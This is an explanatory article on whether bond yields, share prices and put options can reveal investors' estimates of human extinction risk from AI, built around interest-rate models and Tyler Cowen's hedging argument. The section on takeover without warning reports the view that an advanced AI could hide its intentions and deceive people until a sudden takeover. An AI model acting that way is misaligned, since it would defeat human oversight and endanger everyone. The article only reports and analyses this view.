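# Can market prices reveal the probability of human extinction?

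## How a market price can contain a probability

People buy and sell claims on uncertain events, such as fire insurance, which pays if a house burns down, and shares, which pay well if a company prospers. How much someone will pay for a claim depends partly on how likely they think the event is, so economists often use the price to estimate a probability. Some now apply this method to human extinction, chiefly from artificial intelligence (AI), while others argue that it fails for extinction.

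The dispute reached a wider public in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), agreed and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade (VandeHei and Allen, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). Commentators quickly began asking about the financial implications, including why anyone should still pay into a pension (The Irish Times, *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030*, 2026) and how bond investors should price a threat to the survival of humanity (GlobalCapital, *If you thought AI was frightening*).

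Investors seemed untroubled by the danger that AI could cause human extinction. *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (Peck, 2026) quoted an analyst at the rating agency S&P who said the end of civilization doesn't come up in meetings. When Anthropic's shares began trading in November, buyers pushed them 17% above the offer price, according to The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026). Whether this means that people with money at stake think the danger is small depends on how a probability gets into a price.

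### State prices

Suppose traders agree that there is a 5% chance of a severe stock-market crash in the coming year. Everybody would survive it, but many people would lose savings or work, so an extra dollar would matter more to them, say twice as much as in a year without a crash. How much would traders pay today for a ticket that pays one dollar if the crash happens and nothing otherwise?

Leave interest aside for the moment. The average payout is 5 cents, but the ticket pays off exactly when dollars count double, so traders will bid above 5 cents. Economists call the price of such a ticket a state price, and its core is a product: the probability of the outcome times the value of money in that outcome. Pennock and Wellman (2013), in *Compact Securities Markets for Pareto Optimal Reallocation of Risk*, derive the full rule, which divides this product by the sum of the same products over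 all outcomes. For the crash:

state price = (0.05 × 2) / (0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 1) = 0.10 / 1.05 ≈ 0.095

The ticket costs about 9.5 cents. The division is needed because a ticket on the crash and a ticket on no crash together pay a dollar for certain, so their prices must add up to a dollar. Someone who reads the price as a probability will put the chance of a crash at 9.5%, nearly double what anyone in the market believes.

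An observer can't detect this mistake from the price alone. A trader who thought the crash had a 9.5% chance, and who valued dollars equally in all outcomes, would buy and sell the ticket at the same prices as a trader who thought it had a 5% chance and valued dollars twice as much in a crash. Pennock and Wellman make the general point that an observer who sees only what people trade can fit a continuous family of beliefs to those trades, each with its own matching values for money. An implied probability therefore always depends on an assumption about what money is worth in each outcome. That assumption is most of the argument when the event is extinction. For ordinary events, economists can at least debate it using evidence on how people save and insure.

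### Discount factors and real interest rates

A dollar next year is usually worth less than a dollar now, and most assets pay something in many outcomes. The discount factor, which finance texts call the stochastic discount factor and write as M, handles both complications. For any future outcome, M is the state price divided by the probability. In the crash example it is about 1.9 in the crash and 0.95 otherwise. The price of any asset is then the average, over all outcomes and weighted by probability, of M times what the asset pays:

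price = E[M × payoff]

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) starts from this equation and adds that M should be zero after extinction, since nobody would be left to value the payment.

The price of a safe bond that pays one dollar whatever happens is the average of M. If that price is 98 cents for a payment a year away, the interest rate is about 2%, and the crash ticket costs 9.3 cents instead of 9.5. A bond that pays a dollar in ten years and sells for 82 cents also yields about 2% a year, compounded. Because a safe bond's payment is fixed, only M can move its price. By contrast, a share price can rise because traders expect larger profits or because they value future money more, and the price alone doesn't show which.

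That holds only if inflation does not reduce what the payment can buy. The real interest rate is the return on a safe loan after inflation, and economists used to estimate it by subtracting a guess at future inflation from an ordinary bond yield. Inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices, make the guess unnecessary. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, prefer them for this reason, though the data go back only 20 or 30 years. These bonds are not perfectly safe, because the indexing is imperfect and governments can default.

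### Complete and incomplete markets

Few people can buy a one-dollar crash ticket directly. The nearest common contract is a put option, which pays its holder if an asset's price falls below a set level by a set date. If a share index stands at 100 and would fall to 50 in the crash, a put with its level at 80 would pay $30 in the crash and nothing in any milder outcome. The put therefore works like 30 tickets. It costs about $2.86, and its average payout is $1.50.

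How much the put adds becomes clear when it is missing. Suppose the index can end the year at 120, at 90 or, in the crash, at 50, and that people can trade only the index and a safe bond. Still ignoring interest, the three state prices a, b and c must satisfy two equations:

a + b + c = 1 (the bond)

120a + 90b + 50c = 100 (the index)

Two equations cannot determine three unknowns, so the crash price c could be anywhere from zero to about 29 cents. Even if everyone accepts that a dollar is worth twice as much in the crash as in either other outcome, the implied probability of a crash could be anything from zero to about 17%. If people can also trade the put at $2.86, that price fixes c at 9.5 cents and, under the same assumption about the dollar's value, the implied probability at 5%.

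A market is complete when people can buy or sell a payment tied to each possible outcome. Prices in a complete market determine a single state price for each outcome, and therefore a single M. Given an assumption about the value of money, they also imply a single probability for each outcome. In an incomplete market, several different Ms fit all the observed prices, so the prices imply only a range of probabilities. That range can be wide even when all traded assets are liquid and carefully priced.

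No real market is complete in the strict sense. Thirty yes-or-no events already combine into more than a billion outcomes, and Pennock and Wellman regard completeness as all but impossible in practice. But a reader of prices seldom needs every ticket. Someone interested in crashes can look at index puts even if no one sells insurance against a wet summer. The contracts on sale only need to cover the outcome in question, or come close enough to narrow the range.

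### Whose beliefs end up in the price

The example assumed that traders agree, which they rarely do. A trader buys the ticket when it looks cheap, given her own beliefs and her own need for money in a crash, and sells when it looks expensive. The more crash tickets she holds, the less she needs another. Trading stops at a price where nobody wants to buy or sell any more. The price aggregates beliefs in the sense that everyone's trades help determine where it settles. Traders also learn from watching the price, so evidence that one of them gathered can reach the others even if they never talk.

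The ticket price is a kind of average of the traders' probabilities, weighted by wealth. It equals that average exactly if every trader has logarithmic utility, meaning that a 1% gain in wealth is worth the same to rich and poor, and if the event leaves total wealth unchanged, as an election roughly might. In that case, if people who together have $1 million think the event has a 10% chance, and people who together have $99 million think 1%, the ticket sells for 1.09 cents. A small, worried group may barely affect the price, even if it knows the most. Its members can increase their influence by betting a larger share of their wealth, provided they expect to collect their winnings.

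A second complication in Pennock and Wellman's account is that people trade for two reasons. They speculate when they think a price is wrong, and they hedge when they want money in a bad outcome, whether or not the price is wrong. It is nearly impossible for an outside observer to tell the two motives apart.

Prices don't have to be right for this to work. A modest form of the efficient-market hypothesis is enough, in which nobody can make easy profits by trading on information that is already public. If a newspaper reports good evidence of a coming crash and the ticket still sells for 9.5 cents, readers will buy it until it is no longer a bargain. The price may later turn out to be badly wrong, but someone who had only read the newspaper had no reliable way to profit from the error. Chow and colleagues make their case conditional on a similar assumption, that markets are efficient at gathering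 information. The mechanism also requires that whoever corrects the price can collect the winnings and spend them, which is easy to overlook because ordinary cases always meet this condition.

### Extinction and rare disasters

Finance has a large literature on rare disasters, but it does not settle whether market prices can reveal the probability of human extinction. In 1988 the economist Thomas Rietz proposed that fear of infrequent economic collapses explains why shares have earned so much more than safe government debt. This gap, known as the equity premium, has averaged about seven percentage points a year in the large rich economies, while the standard model without disasters predicts less than 0.2 points.

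Barro (2006), in *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century*, checked Rietz's idea against history. He counted 60 episodes in 35 countries in which output per person fell by 15% or more, which implies a 1.7% chance per country per year. The largest fall was 64%. During the Great Depression, shares in the countries with data lost an average of 15.3% a year after inflation, while short-term government bills gained 7.5%. People who want protection when money is scarce will therefore accept a low return on bills in normal times. The pattern is weaker in war. In the Second World War, bills did slightly worse than shares, losing 18.0% a year against 13.5%, largely because of inflation. Barro and Ursua (2011), in *Rare Macroeconomic Disasters*, later used output records for 40 countries and found that disasters of the observed size still fit the average premium.

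Disasters like these distort prices far more than the crash in the earlier example. *Rare Events and the Equity Premium* (Barro 2005), an earlier version of the work, assumes a degree of risk aversion at which halving a person's consumption makes an extra dollar eight times as valuable to them. If such a halving had a 1% chance of happening, the state-price rule implies that a ticket paying $1 if it happened would cost about 7.5 cents. Reading that price as a probability would overstate the risk more than sevenfold. In Barro's model, adding a 1% yearly chance of such a halving cuts the safe real interest rate from 9.3% to 2.6% and widens the gap between the returns on shares and safe debt from 0.1 to 3.4 percentage points.

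The catastrophes discussed so far leave survivors, who still hold assets and can spend what they pay. Barro's 2005 model treats the end of the world, in which everyone dies, as a separate kind of event. Its examples are all-out nuclear war and an asteroid strike, and shares and bonds both return minus 100%. A higher chance of such an event raises the rates of return on shares and bonds by the same amount. The gap between them, the equity premium, therefore doesn't change, so the main evidence in the rare-disaster literature carries no information about extinction. Fear of extinction also raises safe interest rates, whereas fear of a depression lowers them. The model gives the same prices for the end of the world as for a total loss of property rights, in which people live on but every claim they own becomes worthless.

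Public estimates often blur the distinction. Some people who quote a "p(doom)", their personal probability of catastrophe from AI, mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control, as Scribner explains in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Estimates also cover different periods. A total chance P of extinction over T years corresponds to a constant yearly risk h = −ln(1 − P)/T, given survival until then. Hubinger's figure, taken as 10% over ten years, gives about 1.05% a year. The Irish Times cites a study of superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) and other experts that put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.38% by the end of the century, or roughly 0.005% a year. The yearly risks differ by a factor of about 200, so even a crude method that could distinguish between them would be useful.

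### Four positions

Chow and colleagues think real interest rates already reflect the probability of extinction, because people who expected extinction would save less, which would let lenders charge more. The economist Tyler Cowen argues that worriers can profit before the end, since signs of a real catastrophe should move markets in advance. Hindustan Times' *You can't trade your way through the AI apocalypse*, which starts from Cowen's challenge to AI pessimists, concludes instead that extinction has no price, because protection is worthless when the seller will not be around to pay. New contracts might supply a price if they pay the pessimist early enough. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026), the economist Bryan Caplan describes paying a pessimist $250 up front in return for $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world is still here on January 1, 2030.

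## The case that interest rates reveal the chance of extinction

Chow and colleagues base their case on the choice between spending money now and saving it. If everyone doubts that they will be alive next year, people save less, and borrowers have to offer higher interest rates to get a loan. This happens even if nobody trades contracts on extinction.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made the argument in a January 2023 post, which gives an extreme example. Suppose everyone thinks humanity has a 50% chance of dying out within a year, and expects their income to stay the same if it survives. Someone who borrows $10 at zero interest expects to repay only $5 on average, so everyone would want to borrow and no one would want to lend. Borrowing stops being attractive only when borrowers must repay $20 on a $10 loan, an interest rate of 100%.

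They turned the post into a paper in November 2023 and have revised it since, most recently in June 2026, while keeping its core claim. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, summarize the 2026 version as arguing that long-term real interest rates would rise whether advanced AI speeds up growth or threatens humanity's existence. Both effects come from consumption smoothing, the wish to spread spending over the years when it does the most good.

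### One household, two years

Take a household that spends C₀ this year and, if it is still alive, C₁ next year. The chance of extinction in between is h, so the chance of survival is 1 − h. The household is also slightly impatient, and multiplies next year's satisfaction by a number β just below one. It tries to make this total as large as possible:

u(C₀) + β(1 − h) u(C₁)

Here u is the satisfaction from a year's spending, and u′ is the satisfaction from one extra dollar. Each extra dollar adds less than the one before. Extinction adds nothing to the total, because nobody is left to be satisfied or dissatisfied.

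Now let the household spend one dollar less this year and lend it at the real interest rate r. It loses u′(C₀) today. If it survives, it gets back 1 + r dollars, each worth u′(C₁). When the expected gain is larger than the loss it lends more, and when the gain is smaller it lends less. It stops where the two are equal:

u′(C₀) = β(1 − h)(1 + r) u′(C₁)

Economists call this the Euler equation. Solving it for the interest rate gives

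1 + r = (1/β) × 1/(1 − h) × u′(C₀)/u′(C₁)

The last factor depends on how much richer the household expects to be. A common assumption is that the value of an extra dollar falls with spending as C^(−1/σ), where σ is the elasticity of substitution, meaning how readily people shift spending between years when the interest rate changes. If σ is 1, doubling someone's spending halves the value of an extra dollar. If σ is 0.5, it cuts that value to a quarter. When spending grows at a rate g, taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

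r = ρ + h + g/σ

Impatience, ρ, is −ln β. Without h, the equation is the Ramsey rule, a standard result in growth economics. Chow and colleagues include the risk of extinction in ρ, but keeping it separate as h shows that each percentage point of yearly risk adds one percentage point to the interest rate, whatever the value of σ.

Approximating −ln(1 − h) as h works for small risks. For large risks, the formula stays exact if h is the converted rate −ln(1 − P)/T and the other rates compound continuously. In the 50% example, h is then 69%, and a debt that compounds continuously at that rate doubles in a year, which offsets the 50% chance of extinction.

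So far the household knows how much it will spend next year. If it doesn't, it saves a little extra as a precaution, because an extra dollar is worth more if times turn out bad. This lowers the interest rate. When growth follows a bell curve with variance V, the condition becomes

r = ρ + h + g/σ − V/(2σ²)

The new term is tiny when growth is steady. If growth typically differs from its average by two percentage points and σ is 1, the term lowers the interest rate by 0.02 points. If the prospect of AI raised that typical difference to 20 points, the term would lower the rate by 2 points. News that raised both expected growth and uncertainty about it could therefore move interest rates up or down.

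Extinction does not belong in the uncertainty term, even though it is the worst outcome. Suppose σ is 1 and there is a 1% chance that everyone's spending halves next year. An extra dollar would be worth twice as much if that happened, so people save more and the interest rate falls by about one point. A 1% chance of extinction raises the rate by about one point, because an extra dollar would then be worth nothing. If people saw a 1% chance of each, the rate would not change.

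The Euler equation describes what a household does at a given interest rate. To predict the rate itself, Chow and colleagues assume for simplicity that the economy's path of spending is fixed. When h rises, everybody tries to spend more today, but there is nothing more to buy, so the rate rises until people no longer want to spend more than they do. In practice, people could also spend more now by investing less, such as by building fewer factories, and spending would then grow more slowly. The lower g would offset part of the rise in h. If investment earned the same return however little of it people did, fear of extinction would slow growth and leave the interest rate unchanged. The formula would still hold, but an observer who used the old growth rate would miss the risk entirely. Returns usually rise as capital becomes scarce, so the offset is probably only partial.

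### From a total chance to an interest rate

The table converts some total chances of extinction into yearly risks and gives the interest rate that each implies, with impatience at 1%, σ at 1 and no allowance for uncertainty:

| Belief | Growth (g) | Yearly extinction risk (h) | Real interest rate (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No risk of extinction | 1% | 0 | 2% |
| 10% chance within ten years | 1% | 1.05% | 3.05% |
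| 50% chance within thirty years | 1% | 2.3% | 4.3% |
| 90% chance within ten years | 1% | 23% | 25% |
| No risk of extinction, explosive growth | 30% | 0 | 31% |

Chow and colleagues use a growth rate of 30% as their benchmark for "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the economy as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The resulting interest rate depends heavily on σ, which economists usually put between 0.2 and 2. With 30% growth, the interest rate is 16% if σ is 2 and 151% if σ is 0.2. The amount added for extinction risk is the same at every value of σ.

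At an interest rate of 2%, a bond that pays one dollar in ten years costs 82 cents. If there is a 10% chance of extinction before it pays, it costs 74 cents, which is 10% less. The discount equals the chance that nobody will be alive to collect, regardless of how much buyers would have valued the money.

### Risk that begins later

The table spreads the risk evenly over time, but many forecasts do not. For example, someone may think AI will be harmless for ten years and very dangerous after that. A bond that pays out before the danger begins loses nothing, so its yield should not change.

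Suppose the extinction risk is zero for ten years and 3% a year from then on, with the other numbers as before. The ten-year interest rate stays at 2%, but the rate agreed today for a loan from year 10 to year 20 is 5%. A 20-year bond covers both decades, so it yields the average, 3.5%, and a 30-year bond yields 4%. Comparing the yields of bonds of different lengths can therefore show when investors expect the risk to start.

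Long-term interest rates also rise less than shorter-term ones when the danger is near and brief. A 10% chance of extinction confined to the next ten years adds 1.05 percentage points to the ten-year rate but only 0.35 points to the 30-year rate.

In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), the interviewer asked whether the argument implies very high interest rates now, given that the universe will eventually run out of usable energy. Halperin answered that only loans lasting until then would carry an infinite rate.

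### Why not look at share prices?

In an appendix to their January 2023 post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish give several reasons not to infer beliefs about AI from the share prices of AI companies, even though these seem a more natural place to look than interest rates. A company that builds transformative AI may never earn the profits, because it has promised to limit them or because its government takes it over. The company that succeeds may also not be on the stock market, and they give OpenAI as an example.

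Their main reason is that hope and fear can cancel out in a share price. Suppose a company's dividends grow at the same rate as the economy, and leave aside the extra return that investors want for bearing risk. The price of the share is then

price = dividend / (r − g) = dividend / (ρ + h + (1/σ − 1)g)

A higher h always lowers the share price. The effect of higher growth depends on σ, because growth raises both future dividends and the interest rate at which investors discount them. If σ is 2, an increase in growth from 1% to 1.5% raises the price from 200 to 400 times the dividend. If σ is 0.5, the same increase lowers it from 50 to 40 times the dividend. Higher growth therefore lowers share prices when σ is below one. The 2023 draft states this condition backwards, although its example, an estimate of 0.1 for σ, fits the correct version.

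Now suppose that σ is 2, and investors raise their forecast of growth from 1% to 1.5% and add a yearly extinction risk of 0.25%. The share price stays at 200 times the dividend, while the interest rate rises from 1.5% to 2%. Chow and colleagues prefer interest rates because higher expected growth and higher extinction risk both raise them.

One reader of the appendix replied that chip makers' share prices are still informative relative to those of other companies, since chip makers should gain the most from an AI boom. Relative prices may be informative about growth, but a result in Andrews and Farboodi shows that they cannot reveal the chance of extinction. The ratio between the prices of two assets that pay on the same date depends only on outcomes in which money still has value, so the chance of extinction does not affect it.

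Interest rates have the opposite weakness. A low rate counts against both explosive growth and extinction, but a high rate doesn't show which of them investors expect. In their January 2023 post, Chow and colleagues modelled transformative AI that arrives with a probability of 2% a year at first, rising to 4%, and then either kills everyone or raises growth to 30%. Raising the chance that it kills everyone from zero to 100% moved the 30-year interest rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. Ten years of 30% growth would make people almost fourteen times richer, and with σ at 1 an extra dollar would be worth about a fourteenth of what it is now. Someone who expects to be that rich therefore has almost as little reason to save as someone who expects to be dead. Andrews and Farboodi point out that in the limit, where people can have anything they want, the value of future money falls to zero, just as it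 does after extinction.

Interest rates can also be high for more ordinary reasons. Technology companies are borrowing heavily to build data centers, and Halperin thinks this is probably raising rates already. In the Future of Life Institute's *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)*, he says there is no definitive way to tell why rates have risen, so he looks for very large moves.

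### Which models keep the extinction term

The formula assumes one typical household that can borrow and lend freely. Chow and colleagues go through the main alternatives in modern finance to see how much depends on this assumption.

Many people cannot borrow when their income drops, so they save in advance. In a benchmark model by the economist Iván Werning, this saving lowers interest rates by a constant amount, which depends on the income risk of whoever is keenest to save. Another percentage point of extinction risk still raises rates by one percentage point. If booms and slumps affect some people's incomes more than others', growth has a stronger or weaker effect on rates, but the effect of extinction risk stays the same.

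Overlapping-generations models replace the long-lived household with people who live for two periods, roughly work and retirement. Growth and extinction risk both still raise the interest rate in these models, so the argument does not require anyone to care about distant descendants. People who care about their children might keep saving even if they expected to die themselves, so Halperin limits his claim about individual deaths to people who do not want to leave an inheritance. The argument about extinction does not need this limit, because the heirs would die too.

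Growth may not raise interest rates if it doesn't make an extra dollar less valuable. In one extreme model, people care only about how their spending compares with the average, so if AI made everybody ten times richer, nobody would feel richer or have a reason to save less. New products could also keep rates from rising. Decker (2025), in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, argues that if goods improve greatly while their prices stay the same, a dollar will buy more satisfaction in the future than it does now. People would then save more, and falling interest rates could be a sign that advanced AI is coming. Neither objection applies to extinction, because both depend on people being alive to spend their money.

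Inequality is a more serious complication. In 2023 Chow and colleagues argued that even if only a small elite expected to gain from AI, its wealth would give it the most influence over interest rates, and its members would want to save less. Later work by the economist Caleb Maresca casts doubt on this. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth in his model jumps from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain that the gains may go to people who own risky assets, while the people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds expect to become poorer. But Maresca's own work doesn't settle whether rates would rise or fall. Using an earlier model in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), he found that rates would rise substantially before AI arrived if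 each household's share of the AI workforce depended on its wealth when AI arrived.

Extinction would kill rich and poor alike, so inequality doesn't change how extinction risk affects interest rates, but it can hide the effect. If the expected benefits of AI were shared so unequally that they lowered long-term rates by one percentage point, a yearly extinction risk of 1% would bring rates back to where they started.

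The extinction term does disappear if people are shortsighted, because neither a coming boom nor a coming extinction then affects how much they save. Chow and colleagues respond that interest rates would still move as long as traders in financial markets looked ahead, even if households didn't. This is easier to believe about a boom, because a trader who foresees one can collect when it comes, while a trader who foresees extinction benefits only if others come to agree with her while there is still time to spend the profit. The draft's summary, that a higher risk of death raises interest rates in all the models, is therefore true only if enough money belongs to people who would themselves save less out of fear, or who expect other investors to share that fear before extinction.

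### The conclusion of January 2023

At the end of 2022, the 30-year real interest rate in the United States was 1.6%. The model in the post predicted 2.8% if nobody expected transformative AI. It predicted 5.9% if investors accepted a well-known forecast by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and a 15% chance that the technology, once developed, would cause extinction. Predicted rates were far higher under forecasts that the technology would arrive sooner. A 50% chance of transformative AI by 2032 added 6.5 percentage points, and a 50% chance by 2027 added 13. Real rates had never gone above 5% in the data Chow and colleagues used.

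They concluded at the time that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive in the next 30 to 50 years or markets were badly underestimating it. If long-term rates should have been three percentage points higher, they estimated, investors in US government bonds stood to lose about $1 trillion when prices corrected. They thought professional traders were unlikely to overlook so much money, so they took the low rates as evidence against short timelines, though only as one piece of evidence among several.

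Chow and colleagues had less support for the part of this conclusion about extinction than for the part about growth. They cited a historical link between real interest rates and economic growth, but found almost no research on how interest rates respond to extinction risk. For that, they relied on studies of individuals who learned that they would live longer or die sooner.

A reader of the post objected that a price can reflect only what traders have thought about, and that hardly any trader had considered the probability of transformative AI. Another replied that when traders ignore an important probability, someone can profit by working it out. Halperin has since conceded that this incentive is weaker when a trade takes years to pay off. He notes that four years before a US presidential election, prediction markets can show absurdly high odds for people who will never win, because betting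 against them ties up money until the election.

By March 2026 the 30-year real rate had risen to 2.75%. Halperin thought monetary policy was the likely reason, and he still saw no sign that markets expected explosive growth within the next decade.

### How much risk a low rate leaves room for

The formula also gives a ceiling for the extinction risk that investors could have in mind. Solving it for h gives

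h = r − ρ − g/σ + V/(2σ²)

People rarely value the future more than the present, and they seldom expect the economy to shrink for decades. So if uncertainty has little effect, h cannot be larger than r. A real rate of 2.75% then allows an extinction risk of at most 2.75% a year, or 56% over thirty years. This ceiling is high, but it requires no estimate of ρ or σ. If impatience and growth are each 1% and σ is 1, the ceiling falls to 0.75% a year, or 20% over thirty years. If growth is instead 1.8%, as in the January 2023 model, these assumptions leave no room for extinction risk.

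Other forces hold interest rates down by an uncertain amount, which makes it hard to infer extinction risk from rates. The January 2023 model predicted a rate of 2.8% without AI, but the actual rate was 1.6%. Simple models of this kind are known to predict rates that are too high, and Chow and colleagues suggest this is partly because they leave out precautionary saving. If the model's assumptions about growth and impatience were right, other forces lowered the rate by at least 1.2 points. If they lowered it by exactly 1.2 points, investors saw no risk of extinction, but if they lowered it by 2.4 points, the actual rate would fit a yearly extinction risk of 1.2%, or 30% over thirty years.

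An error of one or two percentage points hardly matters for the most alarming forecasts. A 50% chance of extinction within ten years should add 6.9 points to the ten-year rate, and other influences on rates seem unlikely to hide an increase that large. Hubinger's estimate of 10% within a decade should add only 1.05 points, which is less than the model's error in 2022. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% by the end of the century would add about 0.005 points.

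## The case that people who expect catastrophe should buy protection against a crash

Interest rates combine the beliefs of everyone who saves or borrows, but Tyler Cowen looks at what individual pessimists do with their own money. He argues that people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe should own something that gains value when markets fall, and that hardly any of them do. He concludes that the pessimists don't fully believe their own forecasts and that market prices don't support those forecasts, though either conclusion could be true without the other.

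Marginal Revolution's *Effective Altruists and finance theory* (2024) lists ten answers Cowen had heard when he asked effective altruists about being "short the market". Effective altruists belong to a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. Shorting a share means borrowing it and selling it in the hope of buying it back for less. Some people answered that they didn't want to gamble or didn't know how to short. Others had already made money on the chip maker Nvidia, didn't know when the world would end, or saw no use for money if it did. Cowen leaves most of these answers for readers to refute, but he responds to the one about gambling by arguing that the trade is a hedge for someone who already expects a disaster. He also finds it odd that people expect AI to be powerful enough to destroy them but not good enough to help them with a trade.

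Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (August 2026) suggests spending just $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options that are far "out of the money", which means they pay out only if prices fall a long way. If nothing bad happens, the buyer can treat the cost as the premium on insurance she didn't need.

The hedge works only if markets recognise the danger while people can still collect and spend money. Cowen thinks most bad AI scenarios include such a period. The buyer can sell her puts before the disaster, because their price rises as soon as other investors become frightened.

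### A boom first, and then death

The journalist Tom Chivers, whom Cowen quotes, objected that shorting shares would lose money if AI makes the economy much larger, which is his median expectation. He also sees a smaller chance that AI kills everyone, in which case shorting would be pointless. Cowen answered that Chivers could buy puts and keep the rest of his money in shares.

Buying puts is safer than shorting if prices rise before they crash. Suppose a share index starts at 100, climbs to 400 during an AI boom, and then falls to 200 as the danger becomes obvious. Someone who shorted $10,000 of shares at the start would be down $30,000 at the peak, and would probably have had to close the position before the fall. Someone who bought a one-year put every year, each set 30% below the current price, would have lost only the premiums by then. Her first put, set at 70, would have expired worthless,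 but one bought at the peak would be set at 280 and pay 80 after the fall.

The same example helps answer two objections that Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies*, attributes to Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who often covers AI risk. Wiblin objected that pessimists don't know which shares to short or when. Cowen replied that nobody needs a ten-year option, and that if the choice of shares matters, the danger can't be very systemic. A put on the whole index avoids that choice. Investors with a more specific fear can make narrower trades. Hindustan Times suggests credit-default swaps, contracts that pay if a borrower defaults, on the debt of regional banks, since smaller firms are more vulnerable to hacking.

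Many pessimists have done the opposite of what Cowen recommends. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, Yglesias (2026) recalls that people worried about AI safety have mostly advised him to buy, starting with Nvidia. They believe that AI will improve very quickly and that this might lead to extinction. The risk of extinction drives their politics, but their investments depend more on the expectation of rapid progress. For investors, the opposing view is that AI is a bubble. Yglesias still finds it a little embarrassing for them that their trades look so much like those of AI optimists.

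Cowen doesn't accept such purchases as evidence of belief. Shares earn a normal return on average even if the buyer's theory is wrong, so owning them is an easy bet. This is a fair point about Nvidia shares, but some of the people Yglesias knows recommend large purchases of out-of-the-money call options on share indexes, which pay only if the market rises a long way. Those calls expire worthless if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, so buying them is evidence that someone expects a boom, though not that they expect extinction.

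Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, puts the chance of doom at 50% and still sees reason to own shares. In *I Raised an AI Investor's P(Doom) Live On Air*, Shapira (2026) predicts that AI will be the best thing that has ever happened to the economy until it stops listening to humans. In the notes to *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*, he replies to Cowen that a pessimist's own valuation of future profits supports a price of 20 times forecast earnings, about what the large American companies in the S&P 500 sell for. If companies pay out all their earnings, an investor who wants a 7% return and expects 2% growth will pay 20 times earnings. So will one who wants the same return but expects 7% growth and a 5% yearly risk of extinction, because the extra growth offsets the extra risk.

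A more formal argument for holding shares appears in *Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* (2025), which excerpts an essay called *The end times portfolio is long* from the blog Model Thinking. The essay models an investor who divides her money between a safe bond, an AI share and a non-AI share. High estimates of doom turn out to have no effect on how much of her portfolio she should keep in shares. With only one kind of share, the standard result of this type is

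fraction of wealth in shares = (μ − r) / (γs²)

where μ is the average return on shares, r is the return on bonds, s measures how much share returns vary and γ is the investor's aversion to risk. If shares beat bonds by five percentage points on average, s is 20% and γ is 2.5, she should keep half her money in shares. The yearly extinction risk h doesn't appear in the formula because extinction, as in Barro's model, would wipe out shares and bonds alike.

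In the model, the average return and variability of shares never change, which rules out a crash shortly before the end. Cowen's case depends on such a crash, so the model doesn't refute it. To add one, suppose shares beat bonds by six points in a normal year and trail them by 50 in a crash. Shares then lose their average advantage when the chance of a crash reaches about 11% a year, and an investor should be short only above that level. If she also expects a boom in which shares beat bonds by 30 points in every year without a crash, the threshold rises to 37.5%. A pessimist who expects AI to be very profitable therefore needs to see a very high chance of a crash before shorting makes sense. She might still want puts even if she thought the chance was much lower, and in his more careful posts Cowen asks only for that.

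### Takeover without warning

The strongest objection to Cowen's case is that the end may come too suddenly for anyone to trade on it. He describes an early version of this objection in Marginal Revolution's *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024). At a conference in Berkeley, several pessimists told him that an advanced AI would deceive people, so its takeover would be a complete surprise. Cowen answered that they were in effect predicting that no further event or argument would ever persuade another investor. He asked why they were already convinced if 20 more years of evidence would convince nobody else.

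In August 2026 Cowen met the objection again, this time from someone on Twitter who thought AIs would control all infrastructure before any human began to worry. Cowen pointed out that this person was already worried, and that other people should notice too as cyberattacks and similar incidents multiply. On Marginal Revolution he calls the contrary view absurd, although he admits it isn't strictly self-contradictory.

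Cowen is right that pessimists can't easily claim both that public evidence of danger is growing and that nobody else will ever see it. But someone can have good reason to expect a coup without expecting the plotters to announce the date. Similarly, if the main worry is an AI that hides its intentions, people may have reason to worry now even if the decisive evidence never becomes public. Rohit, who writes the blog Strange Loop Canon, was sympathetic to Cowen at the start of an essay on the subject and asked why pessimists don't keep renewing long-dated puts. By the end he conceded that people who expect a truly sudden end have no bet available, though he added that nobody could test such a belief.

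Even when warnings spread, share prices may not fall. Two months after Coxon's resignation, investors were still bidding up Anthropic's shares. People can find a danger plausible and still expect high profits in the meantime.

Fear of extinction would also have to be severe to make a put pay off by itself. If investors come to see a 10% chance of extinction in the next year, and their expectations are otherwise unchanged, share prices fall by about 10%, as does the price of a bond that pays after the danger. A put set 30% below the current price would therefore pay only if investors saw more than a 30% chance of extinction within the year. Lasting fear has a larger effect. A share that sells for 20 times its dividend would lose half its value if investors permanently added five percentage points to their estimate of h.

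A smaller warning, such as a major cyberattack that led governments to ban the most advanced AI, could still cause a crash by damaging profits. The puts would then pay out, but the ban might also prevent extinction. Some of the warnings most likely to make a pessimist money are therefore those that lead people to avert the disaster.

### What the premiums buy

Suppose a pessimist spends $5,000 a year on puts that pay 20 times their cost in a crash and nothing otherwise. A crash would bring her $100,000, so she breaks even on average if the chance of a crash is 5% a year. Now suppose that h is 1%, and that half the paths to extinction include a warning period in which shares crash. In the other half, everyone dies before she can collect. The paths to extinction then return, on average,

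0.01 × 0.5 × $100,000 = $500 a year

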